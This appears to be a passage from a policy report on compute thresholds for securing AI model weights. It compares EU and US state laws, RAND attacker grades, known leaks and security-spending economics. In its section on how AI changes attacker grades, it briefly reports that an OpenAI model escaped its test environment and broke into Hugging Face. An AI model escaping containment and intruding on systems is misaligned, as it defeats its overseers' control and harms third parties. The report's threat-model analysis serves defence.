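Compute determines whether a provider is presumed to need these protections, but the Code lets the provider phase them in as the model becomes more capable. This resembles Heim and Koessler's idea of using compute as a first filter. The provider again faces the timing problem, because it has to predict when a model in training will become capable enough to need the next measure.

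The Code exempts a model from the security commitment if its capabilities are inferior to those of at least one model that anyone can download, because a thief would gain little by stealing it. But the Code doesn't specify how to judge a model that is worse than the downloadable one at most tasks and better at one dangerous task. An early checkpoint might also qualify for the exemption and then lose it a few weeks later as training continues, so a developer that relied on the exemption would need the full protections ready before then. For a model that isn't exempt, the commitment ends only when the developer publishes the weights or securely deletes them.

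The AI Office learns about security in stages. A signatory must confirm its general safety and security framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release, then give the AI Office access to it within five business days. The framework broadly describes the measures each level of risk would require. The detailed report on a particular model's security is due only when the model reaches the market, and the AI Office can allow a further 15 business days. If training takes a long time, the Office may see the framework during the run but not receive the detailed report until months after there were weights to steal. If someone steals the weights, the Code gives the company five days from becoming aware of the breach to send a first report.

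### Rebutting the EU's presumption

A provider whose model passed 10^25 FLOP can argue that the model doesn't present systemic risk. It submits its arguments with its notification and bears the burden of proof. The European Commission's guidelines describe two possible arguments.

The provider can argue that the model lacks "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced models. It should support the argument with results from standard tests, or forecasts if the model isn't finished. The Commission strongly advises adding any other information relevant to capability, such as the model's design and size, the amount and selection of data, the training methods and the tools the model will be able to use.

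Alternatively, the provider can accept that the model has such capabilities but argue that its particular characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risk. Safeguards don't count for this purpose, because in the Commission's view a dangerous model behind strong defences still poses a risk that the provider must keep managing. A developer therefore can't avoid the security duty by showing that the model is already well protected.

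The Commission then examines whether the arguments "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It considers the test results and how far the compute exceeds the threshold, and compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time. A model trained with 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP and well behind the leaders on every test would have a reasonable case, which would get stronger each year as the leading models improved.

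If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends the provider a draft decision, lets it respond and gives it access to the file. The duties continue in the meantime. If the Commission accepts the arguments, the duties stop when it informs the provider. The provider has to notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or turn out to have been wrong, and the Commission can then reverse its decision. It can also designate the model later on other grounds. The provider of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

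A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that its model will pass the threshold. This is often before training starts, so the developer's main evidence in this procedure will be the kind of forecast that Heim and Koessler distrust. The developer shouldn't plan on winning the argument, and it would need adequate security for the early part of the run anyway, because the duties apply while the Commission decides.

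### Enforcement, and the case for a higher threshold

The duties for new models took effect on 2 August 2025, but the European Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026. It can now request information, examine models, require changes, have a model withdrawn from the market, and impose fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*, providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models from before August 2025 comply.

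The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* says the Commission prefers to start with technical discussions with companies and use its formal powers if those aren't enough. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about Article 55, which contains the security duty. Mills (2026) reported in *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* that more than 30 companies received requests.

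The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety and security chapter think the threshold is becoming too low. They wrote the chapter assuming it would apply to about 5 to 15 providers. In a statement published with the final text, they warned of estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 FLOP within a few years. They asked the Commission to raise the threshold, make rebuttals quick and reliable, or look at measures other than compute.

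One concern about the threshold is that the Code's measures, including those for security, are expensive, and a company with a model far behind the frontier would gain little from most of them. Raising the threshold would spare such companies, but it would also remove the presumption from efficient models that are more capable than their compute suggests. The Commission would then have to find and designate those models itself. The Act already lets the Commission change the threshold as technology develops, but it had not done so by late July 2026.

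### California, New York and Illinois

A year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which has been in force since 1 January 2026. It defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including those used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other significant modifications. A company becomes a "frontier developer" when it has trained such a model, or has started training a model and intends to use that much compute.

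The main security provision applies only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year. They must write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. Among other things, the framework must describe how they secure unreleased weights against unauthorised modification or transfer by insiders and outsiders. They can leave out details that would endanger their security if published.

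SB 53 requires more than a report but less than SB 1047 would have. It sets no minimum for the protections and doesn't require them to be reasonable or adequate. But once a company has published its framework, the state can hold it to its commitments, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. This gives companies an incentive to promise little. Publication partly offsets that incentive, because customers, investors and rival companies can read the framework.

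Under SB 53, unauthorised access to model weights, or their exfiltration, counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer must report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office within 15 days of discovering it, or to an appropriate authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. In the EU, a developer would have to report the theft of weights even if no one had been hurt.

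The version of New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 was stricter than the final law. It would have required large developers to have a detailed safety and security protocol, including reasonable protections against sophisticated attackers, and barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators on amendments that brought it close to California's law.

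The amended Act uses the same thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, and it also requires developers to publish a framework that covers the security of weights. It gives them only 72 hours to report a safety incident and creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Penalties can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

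Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. The Act mirrors the California and New York laws and covers the largest models, with more than $500 million in annual revenue and "massive computing power" used in training (Dougherty, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*, 2026). Companies must develop risk-reduction frameworks and undergo annual independent audits (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). Outside audits could help with the main weakness of the other two laws, which is their heavy reliance on the developer's own account of its security. The Illinois law also names development among the activities it covers, according to 虎嗅网, but the main disclosures under the state laws still come at release.

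### Federal law and China

The United States has no federal law that ties the security of model weights to training compute. In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The executive order can't repeal those laws, so developers have to comply with them until an act of Congress or a court ruling overrides them.

According to Mills, Senators Brian Schatz and Mark Warner introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act in September 2026. The bill would create a permanent AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department and allow penalties of up to $250,000 per violation per day. It is not law, so a developer starting a run now has no duties under it.

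China regulates generative AI mainly through the services that companies offer. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China and exclude models that companies develop but don't offer to that public. The amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, supports AI research and calls for better monitoring of risks. Neither sets a compute threshold. 虎嗅网 advises Chinese companies to build controls into training and testing now because it expects foreign laws to move toward requiring them.

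### The invented run under the laws in force

Suppose the company behind the invented run has annual revenue above $500 million, does business in California and plans to sell the model in the EU.

In the EU, pre-training alone takes almost ten times the threshold, so post-training doesn't change the outcome. The company will know this from its estimate, so it should notify the Commission within two weeks, probably before training begins. The reported figure should include planned post-training, so it would be 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. At more than twelve times the threshold, a rebuttal would be very unlikely to succeed unless something had gone badly wrong with the model.

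The exact start of the EU security duty is less clear. The Commission's guidelines require a provider to comply from the moment its model meets the legal condition. Read strictly, that could mean when the compute already used passes 10^25 FLOP, on the eleventh day of this 100-day pre-training run. But the guidelines also count the model's lifecycle from the first day of pre-training. A company could hardly install its defences in the ten days between, so it needs them in place on the first day under either reading.

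Pre-training alone falls 4% short of 10^26 operations, but California's SB 53 also counts post-training, which takes the run over the threshold. Because the company plans the post-training from the outset, it becomes a large frontier developer on the day training starts, if it wasn't one already. It must then have a published framework and protect the weights as that framework describes.

If the company had instead planned only pre-training and decided on reinforcement learning afterwards, California's duties for this model would have begun with that decision, or at the latest when total compute passed 10^26, about 17 days into post-training at 10% utilisation. By then the pre-trained weights would have been on the servers for weeks without creating any duty under SB 53, although the EU duty would have applied to them throughout.

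Revenue can matter as much as compute. If a start-up with annual revenue of $100 million trained the same model, California would require it to file a report at release and give notice of critical incidents, but not to have a framework for protecting the weights. The EU's classification does not depend on revenue. The New York Act will apply to the larger company from January 2027, on much the same terms as California's.

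| Rule | Compute threshold | When the duty begins | What it requires for weights | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 | When the company plans training | A report on security | Revoked January 2025 |
| California SB 1047 | 10^26, and cost over $100 million | Before training | Reasonable protection | Vetoed September 2024 |
| US export rule | 10^26 | Before export | A licence to send weights abroad | Dropped May 2025, before companies had to comply |
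| EU AI Act | 10^25 | Notice within two weeks of knowing; protection during training | Adequate protection, and reports of theft | In force; enforceable since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26; framework only if revenue exceeds $500 million | When training starts | A published security plan that the company must follow | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10^26, and revenue over $500 million | From January 2027 | A published security plan that the company must follow | Signed, not yet in effect |
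| Illinois Safety Measures Act | "Massive computing power", and revenue over $500 million | Covers development; main disclosures at release | A risk framework and yearly audits | Signed July 2026 |

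## Who would steal a model, and how much protection is worth

The laws that apply above a compute threshold mostly leave a developer to decide which attackers it should be able to stop. To decide, it needs to know who might want the weights, what resources they could use, and how much a theft would harm the company and everyone else.

### Five grades of attacker

RAND grades attackers by the resources behind a single operation, and each grade's definition describes roughly the most capable operation in that grade. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who extended RAND's study to cover research know-how, reprinted the full definitions unchanged in 2026.

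| Grade | People and time | Budget | What they start with |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateurs | One person with limited expertise, for several days | Up to $1,000 | No tools or access |
| OC2: professional opportunists | One broadly capable person, for several weeks | Up to $10,000 | Their own hacking infrastructure |
| OC3: crime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals, for several months | Up to $1 million | Major hacking infrastructure; an insider has far fewer resources but legitimate access |
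| OC4: standard operations by leading states | 100 specialists in hacking, spying and physical operations, for a year | Up to $10 million | Vast infrastructure, legal cover and the power to intercept communications |
| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, for several years | Up to $1 billion | State infrastructure and access built over decades |

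The budgets grow tenfold from OC1 to OC2 and from OC3 to OC4, but a hundredfold from OC2 to OC3 and from OC4 to OC5. Going from SL4 to SL5 is therefore a much bigger step than it looks from the numbering. A state may also pay less for an operation than these budgets imply. RAND points out that states keep and reuse their tools, so one more attack costs them much less than it would cost someone building everything from scratch.

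OC3 covers both criminal groups, which have money and skill but start outside the company, and dishonest researchers, who may know little about hacking but already have access. RAND grouped them because defending against either takes a similar investment, though the measures only partly overlap.

Rodriguez and Harris's *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models* (2024), a podcast interview with the lead author of RAND's study, explains the top two grades, OC4 and OC5. Most countries can reach OC4 at most. The most capable states can carry out more than 100 OC4 operations a year. Nevo compares OC4 to a country's regular army and OC5 to its special forces.

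Nevo also illustrates the insider threat with a calculation. Suppose 50 employees can copy the weights, and the company is 98% sure that any given one of them won't leak them. If the employees act independently, the chance of at least one leak is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64%. With only five such employees, it would be about 10%. The 98% is illustrative, but small individual risks add up in the same way whatever the figure.

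### How RAND scored the attacks

RAND interviewed 32 experts for its 2024 study. Twenty-two of them worked on security: eight at leading AI companies, six elsewhere in industry, six in government and two as specialists in insider threats. The other ten were senior staff at AI companies or independent experts who had worked at such companies.

The researchers used the interviews and published sources to list 38 ways to steal weights, in nine categories that range from running unauthorised software to bribery, break-ins and tampering with suppliers' products. They included a method if they found evidence that someone had used it on a real system, or if several experts vouched for cases that weren't public. They also included some newer methods that most of the experts who commented considered likely.

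The experts rated how feasible each method was for each grade of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with only SL1 protection. An attack counted as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if copying them would take further methods. The researchers then showed the experts draft scores, asked for corrections and held in-person workshops to discuss the scores.

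The final scores are a rough centre of the experts' opinions. Most experts commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers. The researchers disregarded opinions that known cases directly contradicted.

These scores helped determine what each security level includes. If a method scored above 1 for OC3 but not for the lower grades, the measures against it went into SL3. Eight methods scored 1 for every grade up to OC3 but higher for OC4 or OC5, so they matter only to a developer that wants to stop states.

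The experts largely agreed about ordinary hacking, the three lower grades and the seriousness of insider threats. They disagreed much more about states and methods outside ordinary hacking, such as physical entry, compromised suppliers and the recruitment of employees. Most agreed that the feasibility of attacks specific to AI was very uncertain. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that a few experts thought standard industry practice would stop even the most capable states, while others thought nothing could. He thinks known attacks refute the first view, and that the second is overstated because states have sometimes failed to get information they wanted.

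Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found a similar split among the 20 experts they consulted. Some from traditional cybersecurity doubted that advanced physical protection was worth the money, while most from intelligence work considered it essential. A developer therefore has fairly solid guidance on stopping criminals but much weaker guidance on stopping states, where protection costs the most.

The scores don't measure how likely a theft is, because they leave out how many groups will try and how often. Each score also covers a single method, so the scores can't show whether a whole chain of methods would succeed against a well-defended company. RAND warns that they may understate the threat, because the experts could rate only methods they knew about and the most advanced attackers often stay hidden for years. The scores could also overstate the threat, since most of the experts worked in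 security and may have been quicker than others to consider an attack feasible.

### How AI changes the grades

RAND defined its grades by an operation's headcount, skills, time and budget. AI weakens the link between these resources and what an attacker can do. RAND acknowledged in 2024 that some attack methods might become much more or less feasible. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held their expert workshop in May 2025, so their newer scores also rest largely on opinions that predate the AI systems of 2026. One of those systems, the OpenAI model that escaped its test environment, carried out a real break-in at Hugging Face.

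An OC3 operation takes ten professionals working full time for three months, or about 4,800 hours of labour. If AI agents could do an hour of that work for $2 (an invented price), the labour would cost $9,600, which is just within the OC2 budget. One capable person could then direct an operation that used to take a crime syndicate.

AI can't give a criminal everything that the higher grades have, such as legal cover, access to communication networks or an agent who has spent years working inside the company. It should therefore narrow the gaps between the lower grades more than it helps anyone reach OC5, and add more to the risk of hacking than to the risk of a physical break-in. It also makes repeated attempts easier, which RAND's scores don't reflect because they describe a single operation. Defenders can use AI to find and fix flaws before attackers exploit them, but an attacker can still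 get in through any opening they miss.

The grades remain useful if a developer judges attackers by what they can do instead of by how many people they have. A prudent developer would treat an OC2 attacker with strong AI as OC3 when defending against hacking. The developer's own AI agents need similar scrutiny, because an agent with permission to work on the weights has an insider's access. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that even an internal coding assistant can reveal restricted information to employees who aren't supposed to see it.

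### Thefts and leaks so far

In March 2023, someone with access to the weights of Meta's LLaMA published them online. Meta had been giving the weights to almost anyone who asked, and Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that the company planned to release them openly anyway. The leak showed that users could easily get around safety training added to a finished model.

An employee of one of Mistral's customers anonymously uploaded the Mistral model, called Miqu, to Hugging Face in January 2024. Nevo doesn't regard either leak as a major security event, because neither company was guarding its weights closely.

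In a third case, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 pages of Google's trade secrets to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network equipment that connects them and the software that combines thousands of them into a supercomputer. Ding was founding an AI company in China at the time, and he told potential investors that he could build such a supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology.

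A jury convicted Ding on 29 January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade-secret theft. On 20 August a federal judge acquitted him of espionage but upheld the theft conviction (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026; Law360, *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*). The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble" and found that the evidence did not prove intentional collusion with the Chinese government.

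In October the United States sanctioned five Chinese entities tied to Ding (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*). Ding is appealing the remaining conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

In all three cases, someone with legitimate access took the material, which supports the experts' concern about insiders. None involved an outsider breaking into a developer's systems to copy closely guarded weights. Ding's case also shows that an insider doesn't need much skill, since even a "feeble" theft continued for almost a year.

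Brass-Gershovich and colleagues explain that a thief can use stolen weights at once, while stolen know-how helps only someone with the chips, data and engineers to apply it. But know-how can improve every later model, so it may be worth more than any single set of weights. Training compute is a poor guide to the value of documents like Ding's, because they described equipment that Google could use for many training runs, large and small.

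The record also doesn't show that larger runs attract more attacks. LLaMA leaked because Meta shared it widely, not because it was unusually large. Its largest version had 65 billion weights and trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which comes to about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly a twentieth of the EU's threshold.

Three cases can't settle the question, because the record leaves out failed attempts and undetected thefts, and companies may have protected their largest models better. Ordinary espionage suggests that capable attackers choose valuable targets. In the SolarWinds attack, which began in 2019, a group linked to Russian intelligence gained hidden access to 18,000 organisations through a software supplier. It then picked out more than 200 high-value targets, including Microsoft and several US government departments, and went undetected for about 14 months. A valuable model probably attracts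 more serious attackers too, but the compute used to train it matters only to the extent that it makes the weights valuable.

### What a thief would save

The invented run uses 28,000 chips for 100 days of pre-training, or about 67 million chip-hours. At an assumed price of $2 an hour, this costs $134 million. Post-training uses the same chips for another 120 days and adds about $162 million. Someone who stole the finished weights would avoid about $296 million in computing costs.

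Running a copy is far cheaper. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 64 of them could hold the model's 4 terabytes of weights with room to spare. At the same price, they would cost $128 an hour, or about $1.1 million a year. At 10% utilisation, the model would generate text for a little under half a cent per thousand tokens, close to RAND's estimate for 2024 models.

The thief would also save the cost of data, staff and failed experiments. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported spending $5.6 million on compute for the final training run of its V3 model, excluding earlier research. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite an estimate that the company had spent well over $500 million on hardware in total.

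A stolen model loses commercial value as better ones appear, and a rival may be able to get some of its abilities without theft by training on its outputs. The model stays useful for longer to someone who wants to cause harm. Nevo's main worry is that people could use a stolen model to do something terrible, which they could still do after its developer had released a better one.

These figures suggest which attackers would find a theft worthwhile. An OC4 operation that spent its full $10 million budget would cost about 3% of what the thief would save in compute. An OC5 operation could cost more than the entire run, so a state with enough chips might prefer to train its own model. But a run four times as large would use about $1.2 billion of compute, more than the OC5 budget. As runs become more expensive, stealing a model becomes more attractive relative to training one, which is a reason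 to increase security with compute.

### How much a company should spend

When someone copies a model, the developer still has it but may lose sales, its lead over competitors and its customers' trust. These losses could be smaller or larger than the $296 million training cost. They probably grow with the cost of the run, because a company spends more on training only if it expects to earn more from the result.

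Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb of the University of Maryland published a widely used model of security spending in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002). In their model, a company loses an amount L if a theft succeeds, and the probability of this is v if the company spends nothing extra on protection. Spending an amount z lowers the probability to S(z). The company should choose z to make its total expected cost as small as possible:

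total expected cost = S(z) × L + z

The company should therefore keep spending until another dollar of security reduces the expected loss by only a dollar. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar helps less than the one before, that the company makes a single decision and cares only about the average outcome, and that attackers don't adapt to the defences. For two broad families of S, they showed that the best amount to spend never exceeds 1/e (about 37%) of v × L, the expected loss without extra protection.

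A simple function from the first family is S(z) = v / (1 + z/k), where k is the amount of spending that halves the probability of theft. If v × L is larger than k, the best spending is:

z = √(k × v × L) − k

If v × L is smaller than k, extra spending costs more than it saves. The table applies this formula to four cases, using invented losses and probabilities and a k of $10 million.

| Case | Loss from theft | Chance without extra protection | 37% limit | Best spending | Remaining chance |
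|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented run, company's own loss | $300 million | 20% | $22 million | $14 million | 8.2% |
| Run worth four times as much | $1.2 billion | 20% | $88 million | $39 million | 4.1% |
| Run worth four times as much and twice as likely to be stolen | $1.2 billion | 40% | $177 million | $59 million | 5.8% |
| Invented run, including losses to others | $3 billion | 20% | $221 million | $67 million | 2.6% |

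When the possible loss quadruples, the best amount to spend on security rises from $14 million to $39 million, a little less than threefold. If the more valuable run also attracts more attacks, it rises about fourfold. A run with an expected loss below $10 million wouldn't justify any extra spending, which is an economic argument for a threshold below which ordinary security is enough.

A company that counts only its own loss will spend too little on security. If criminals used the stolen model for cyberattacks, for example, other people would bear much of the damage. Suppose their losses came to $2.7 billion. The company would still spend only $14 million and leave an 8.2% chance of theft. If it counted everyone's losses, it would spend $67 million and reduce the chance to 2.6%. Gordon, Loeb and two colleagues added such outside losses to the spending model in 2015 and found that they justify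 extra spending of up to 37% of the expected outside losses.

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, notes in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer* that if the public never finds out about a theft, users and national security may be harmed while the company suffers no direct loss. Legal duties to protect weights and report thefts can partly correct this.

The 37% limit doesn't hold for every kind of protection. Jan Willemson showed in 2006 that it can be worth spending 50% of the expected loss even when Gordon and Loeb's conditions are met. Defence against states may not meet those conditions, because the first few million dollars may achieve little until the developer has closed most of the ways in.

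In one of Gordon and Loeb's two families, the best spending even falls to zero as theft becomes almost certain, because protection then has too little effect. This is a weak reason for a company to give up on stopping states, because Gordon and Loeb did not intend their model for catastrophic losses, and the theft of a sufficiently dangerous AI model could cause one. Their model is more useful for understanding how spending should grow with a run's value than for setting a budget.

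### The cost of slower work

Brundage argues that the main drawback of security is that it slows down research and products. If fewer employees can use the weights, fewer can contribute to the project, and if teams can't share information, fewer people work on each problem. Brundage thinks no leading company is more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. A company therefore couldn't accept a measure that slowed its research by half or drove its researchers to a rival.

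Delays are costly even without counting the lost lead. At $2 per chip-hour, the invented run's chips cost about $1.3 million a day. Leaving them idle for 11 days for security would cost as much as the entire $14 million that the company should spend on protection in its own interest. A larger run uses more chips, so each day of delay would cost more, just as a theft would. This favors measures that cause little delay, especially for large runs.

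Brundage uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that protecting AI from sophisticated state attackers is either impossible or not worth the delay. He accepts that companies can't protect everything. Research ideas are too easy to remember and pass on, and many models don't need strong protection. But the weights of the most capable models are more practical to protect, because they are very large files and almost nobody, even within the company, needs direct access to them. Researchers and customers can use a model through a restricted connection that doesn't let them copy it.

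Brundage points out that the world already protects some valuable things that people need to use, such as the secret cryptographic keys behind secure websites, which companies guard while billions of people rely on them every day. He thinks the aim should be to make stealing a model's weights much more expensive than recreating them. He wants governments and companies to share the cost of developing the necessary tools, so that no company has to solve the problem alone.

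This argument is more convincing for finished models than for models in training. A cryptographic key can stay inside a small, specialised device, but during training the weights are spread across thousands of chips, and engineers may need to investigate faults quickly. Restricting access is therefore likely to cause more delay during training than afterwards.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted had a similar disagreement about protecting research know-how. Some wanted strong security and others stressed its costs, but both groups generally accepted that it was needed and that it was costly. They disagreed about whether it was worth the disruption for a particular company.

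Some measures reduce the risk a lot without much disruption. If 45 of the 50 employees in Nevo's example can do their jobs through a restricted connection, the company loses very little by removing their ability to copy the weights.

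## Choosing the thresholds and a security level for each

A developer that plans several runs a year can decide in advance how much protection each size of run gets, so that no team has to argue about attackers and delays while its chips sit idle. To do this, the developer must choose how many thresholds to use, whether to make them fixed numbers, and how close they should be to the size of the world's largest runs.

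### One threshold or several

With a single threshold, the developer needs only two sets of protections and has only one threshold to dispute. That works well for a duty that takes little work, such as notifying a regulator, but less well for security. If the threshold is 10^26 FLOP, a run just above it gets the same protection as one fifty times larger. A team planning a run of 1.05 × 10^26 FLOP could also avoid all the extra security work by cutting its training data by 5%.

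With several thresholds, each one adds less protection, so a run on the wrong side of a threshold is less badly over- or underprotected. But the thresholds have to be far apart, because an estimate of compute can be off by 30% and compute is only a rough guide to danger. Separate thresholds at 10^26 and 2 × 10^26 would do very little to distinguish more dangerous runs from less dangerous ones. Each threshold also has to bring a real difference in protection, and RAND distinguishes only five security levels.

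Steps a factor of ten apart meet both conditions and give the developer some time to prepare. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. A developer whose runs grew at that pace would take about 17 months to get from one step to the next.

### How large the largest runs are now

In 2024 Heim and Koessler placed the frontier between 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and they knew of no model officially reported above that range. The largest runs are now roughly ten times bigger. The largest Epoch AI lists is xAI's Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Bhatia's 2026 New York Times article, *Quanti calcoli servono per far funzionare l’intelligenza artificiale*, gives almost 10^27 FLOP for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

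Anthropic has stated that most of its 2026 Claude models took no more than 10^26 FLOP. According to backslashN (2026), in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, that figure includes post-training, and many of the models used considerably less. A commenter pointed out in reply that Anthropic's largest models could still have used more, and considered 3 × 10^26 FLOP as a possible figure for Claude Fable 5.0. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* quotes Ryan Greenblatt's guess of around 10^27 FLOP for Claude Mythos.

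Most of these figures are outsiders' estimates. Ritchie (2026), in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, writes that such estimates can be off by up to a factor of 30, and that almost none of the past year's leading models has even a rough one. The largest run could be well above 10^27. Grok 4 was the largest known run in September 2025, and fivefold annual growth since then would have produced a run of about 3.5 × 10^27 by December 2026. Either growth has slowed or the largest runs aren't public.

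Counting the models above each threshold is just as hard. In mid-2025 Epoch AI listed 33 models at or above 10^25 FLOP and 22 more that it couldn't rule out. Only two of the 33 had estimates above 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, at 4.6 × 10^26, and Claude Opus 4, at 1.5 × 10^26. The estimate for Claude Opus 4 was speculative, and the true figure could have been as low as 5 × 10^25.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 by the start of 2027 (plausibly 10 to 80) and more than 200 by the start of 2030. It counted a base model and its post-trained variants as one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, forecast 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028. Anthropic's statement suggests the 10^26 projection may be too high, at least for companies that have found ways to get more from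 less compute.

### A fixed number or a distance from the largest run

A fixed threshold lets a developer know years ahead which of its runs will be covered, without knowing anything about its rivals, but it covers more runs every year. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold that moves automatically, for example by staying at a tenth of the compute of the largest run. This would keep the number of covered models much steadier. In Epoch AI's median projection, 235 notable models exceed 10^26 FLOP by 2030, but only 11 of the models released that year use more than a tenth of the largest run's compute.

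That steadiness matters a lot to a regulator with a small staff. For a developer, the choice depends more on why it is guarding the weights. A stolen model loses commercial value as rivals overtake it, but it remains useful to someone who wants to cause harm. If the threshold rose with the frontier, the next model of that size would get weaker protection despite being just as dangerous. Fixed thresholds are therefore the better basis for security, provided someone reviews them.

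A relative threshold also requires an estimate of the largest run's compute. A tenth of Grok 4's compute is 5 × 10^25 FLOP, and a tenth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra is almost 10^26 FLOP. A run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP would exceed a threshold based on Grok 4 but not one based on GPT-6 Astra. Overestimating the largest run raises the threshold and weakens security, so a cautious developer would use the lowest credible estimate.

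A rule for choosing among sources could come from RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will a U.S. or non-U.S. entity train an artificial intelligence model* (2025), a forecasting question about the first run of 10^27 FLOP. The organisers will use developers' statements first, then Epoch AI's estimates. If neither is available, they will consult experts or other research organisations.

### Below, at or above the frontier

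Heim and Koessler consider three positions for a threshold. A threshold above the frontier covers only models from training runs larger than any before, whose abilities are the hardest to predict. It burdens the fewest developers but may miss models that are already dangerous. A threshold at the frontier also covers the best existing models, which makes sense if those show warning signs. A threshold below the frontier leaves a wide safety margin but causes the most false alarms. They think a threshold this low could become justified if society adapts too slowly to increasingly capable models.

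The invented run, at 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP, would have been above the frontier in 2024. In December 2026 it is near the bottom of the frontier range, at a quarter the size of Grok 4 and about an eighth of the figure for GPT-6 Astra.

Given Anthropic's statement, a developer needs at least a moderate level of security for runs well below the largest. Some of the Claude models under 10^26 FLOP advanced the frontier of capability, and a developer that reserved serious protection for runs near 10^27 FLOP would have left those models with ordinary defences.

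Specialised models need a separate rule. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for narrow biological tasks, such as predicting protein structure, generally take about a hundredth of the compute of general-purpose models. Their abilities also depend much more on data quality, and researchers know less about how these tools improve with compute. A threshold low enough to include them would also cover many harmless projects, so a developer should judge these tools by their data and purpose.

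### What each kind of mistake costs

A threshold that is too low burdens harmless runs and gives regulators more reports to check, while one that is too high leaves a dangerous model exposed. The developer can compare these costs by working out how likely a run must be to produce a dangerous model before a measure is worthwhile:

break-even probability = cost of the measure ÷ expected loss it prevents if the model is dangerous

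Suppose the theft of a dangerous model would cause $3 billion of harm to the company and everyone else. One measure costs $3 million and lowers the chance of theft by 10 percentage points. If the model is dangerous, this prevents an expected loss of $300 million, so the measure is worthwhile if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds 1%. A stricter set of measures costs $60 million, mostly through slower work, and lowers the chance of theft by another 10 points. It is worthwhile only if that chance exceeds 20%. (All these figures are invented.)

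Many modest runs would meet the 1% test, but far fewer would meet the 20% test. Costly measures therefore call for a higher compute threshold, where a larger share of models is likely to be dangerous. These measures can also become worthwhile with no change in compute, for example if evaluations of a checkpoint raise the developer's estimate of the chance that the model is dangerous from 5% to 30%.

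Heim and Koessler oppose using compute alone to decide the final protective measures, except when the threshold is so high that it affects only a few companies with ample resources. A false alarm burdens those companies less, and a regulator can discuss each case with them.

### A buffer for later post-training

A pre-trained model shows only part of what its weights will be able to do. Heim and Koessler therefore advise regulators to base thresholds on the abilities of finished systems. They also suggest a roughly tenfold safety buffer for post-training methods that don't exist yet. This buffer is especially relevant to theft, because a thief can keep the weights and apply newer methods to them later.

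Suppose a developer concludes that finished systems become dangerous at 10^27 FLOP with today's methods. It would start the stronger protection at 10^26 FLOP with the full tenfold buffer, or at about 3.3 × 10^26 FLOP with a buffer of three. It could get the same result by leaving the threshold at 10^27 FLOP and multiplying each run's estimated compute by the buffer, but it shouldn't do both.

A buffer adds false alarms, so its size should depend on the cost of the measure and on how long a stolen copy would stay useful. A factor of ten is easy to justify for a cheap measure. For an expensive one, a buffer that large makes more sense where nobody has experience with models of that size.

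### When to move a threshold

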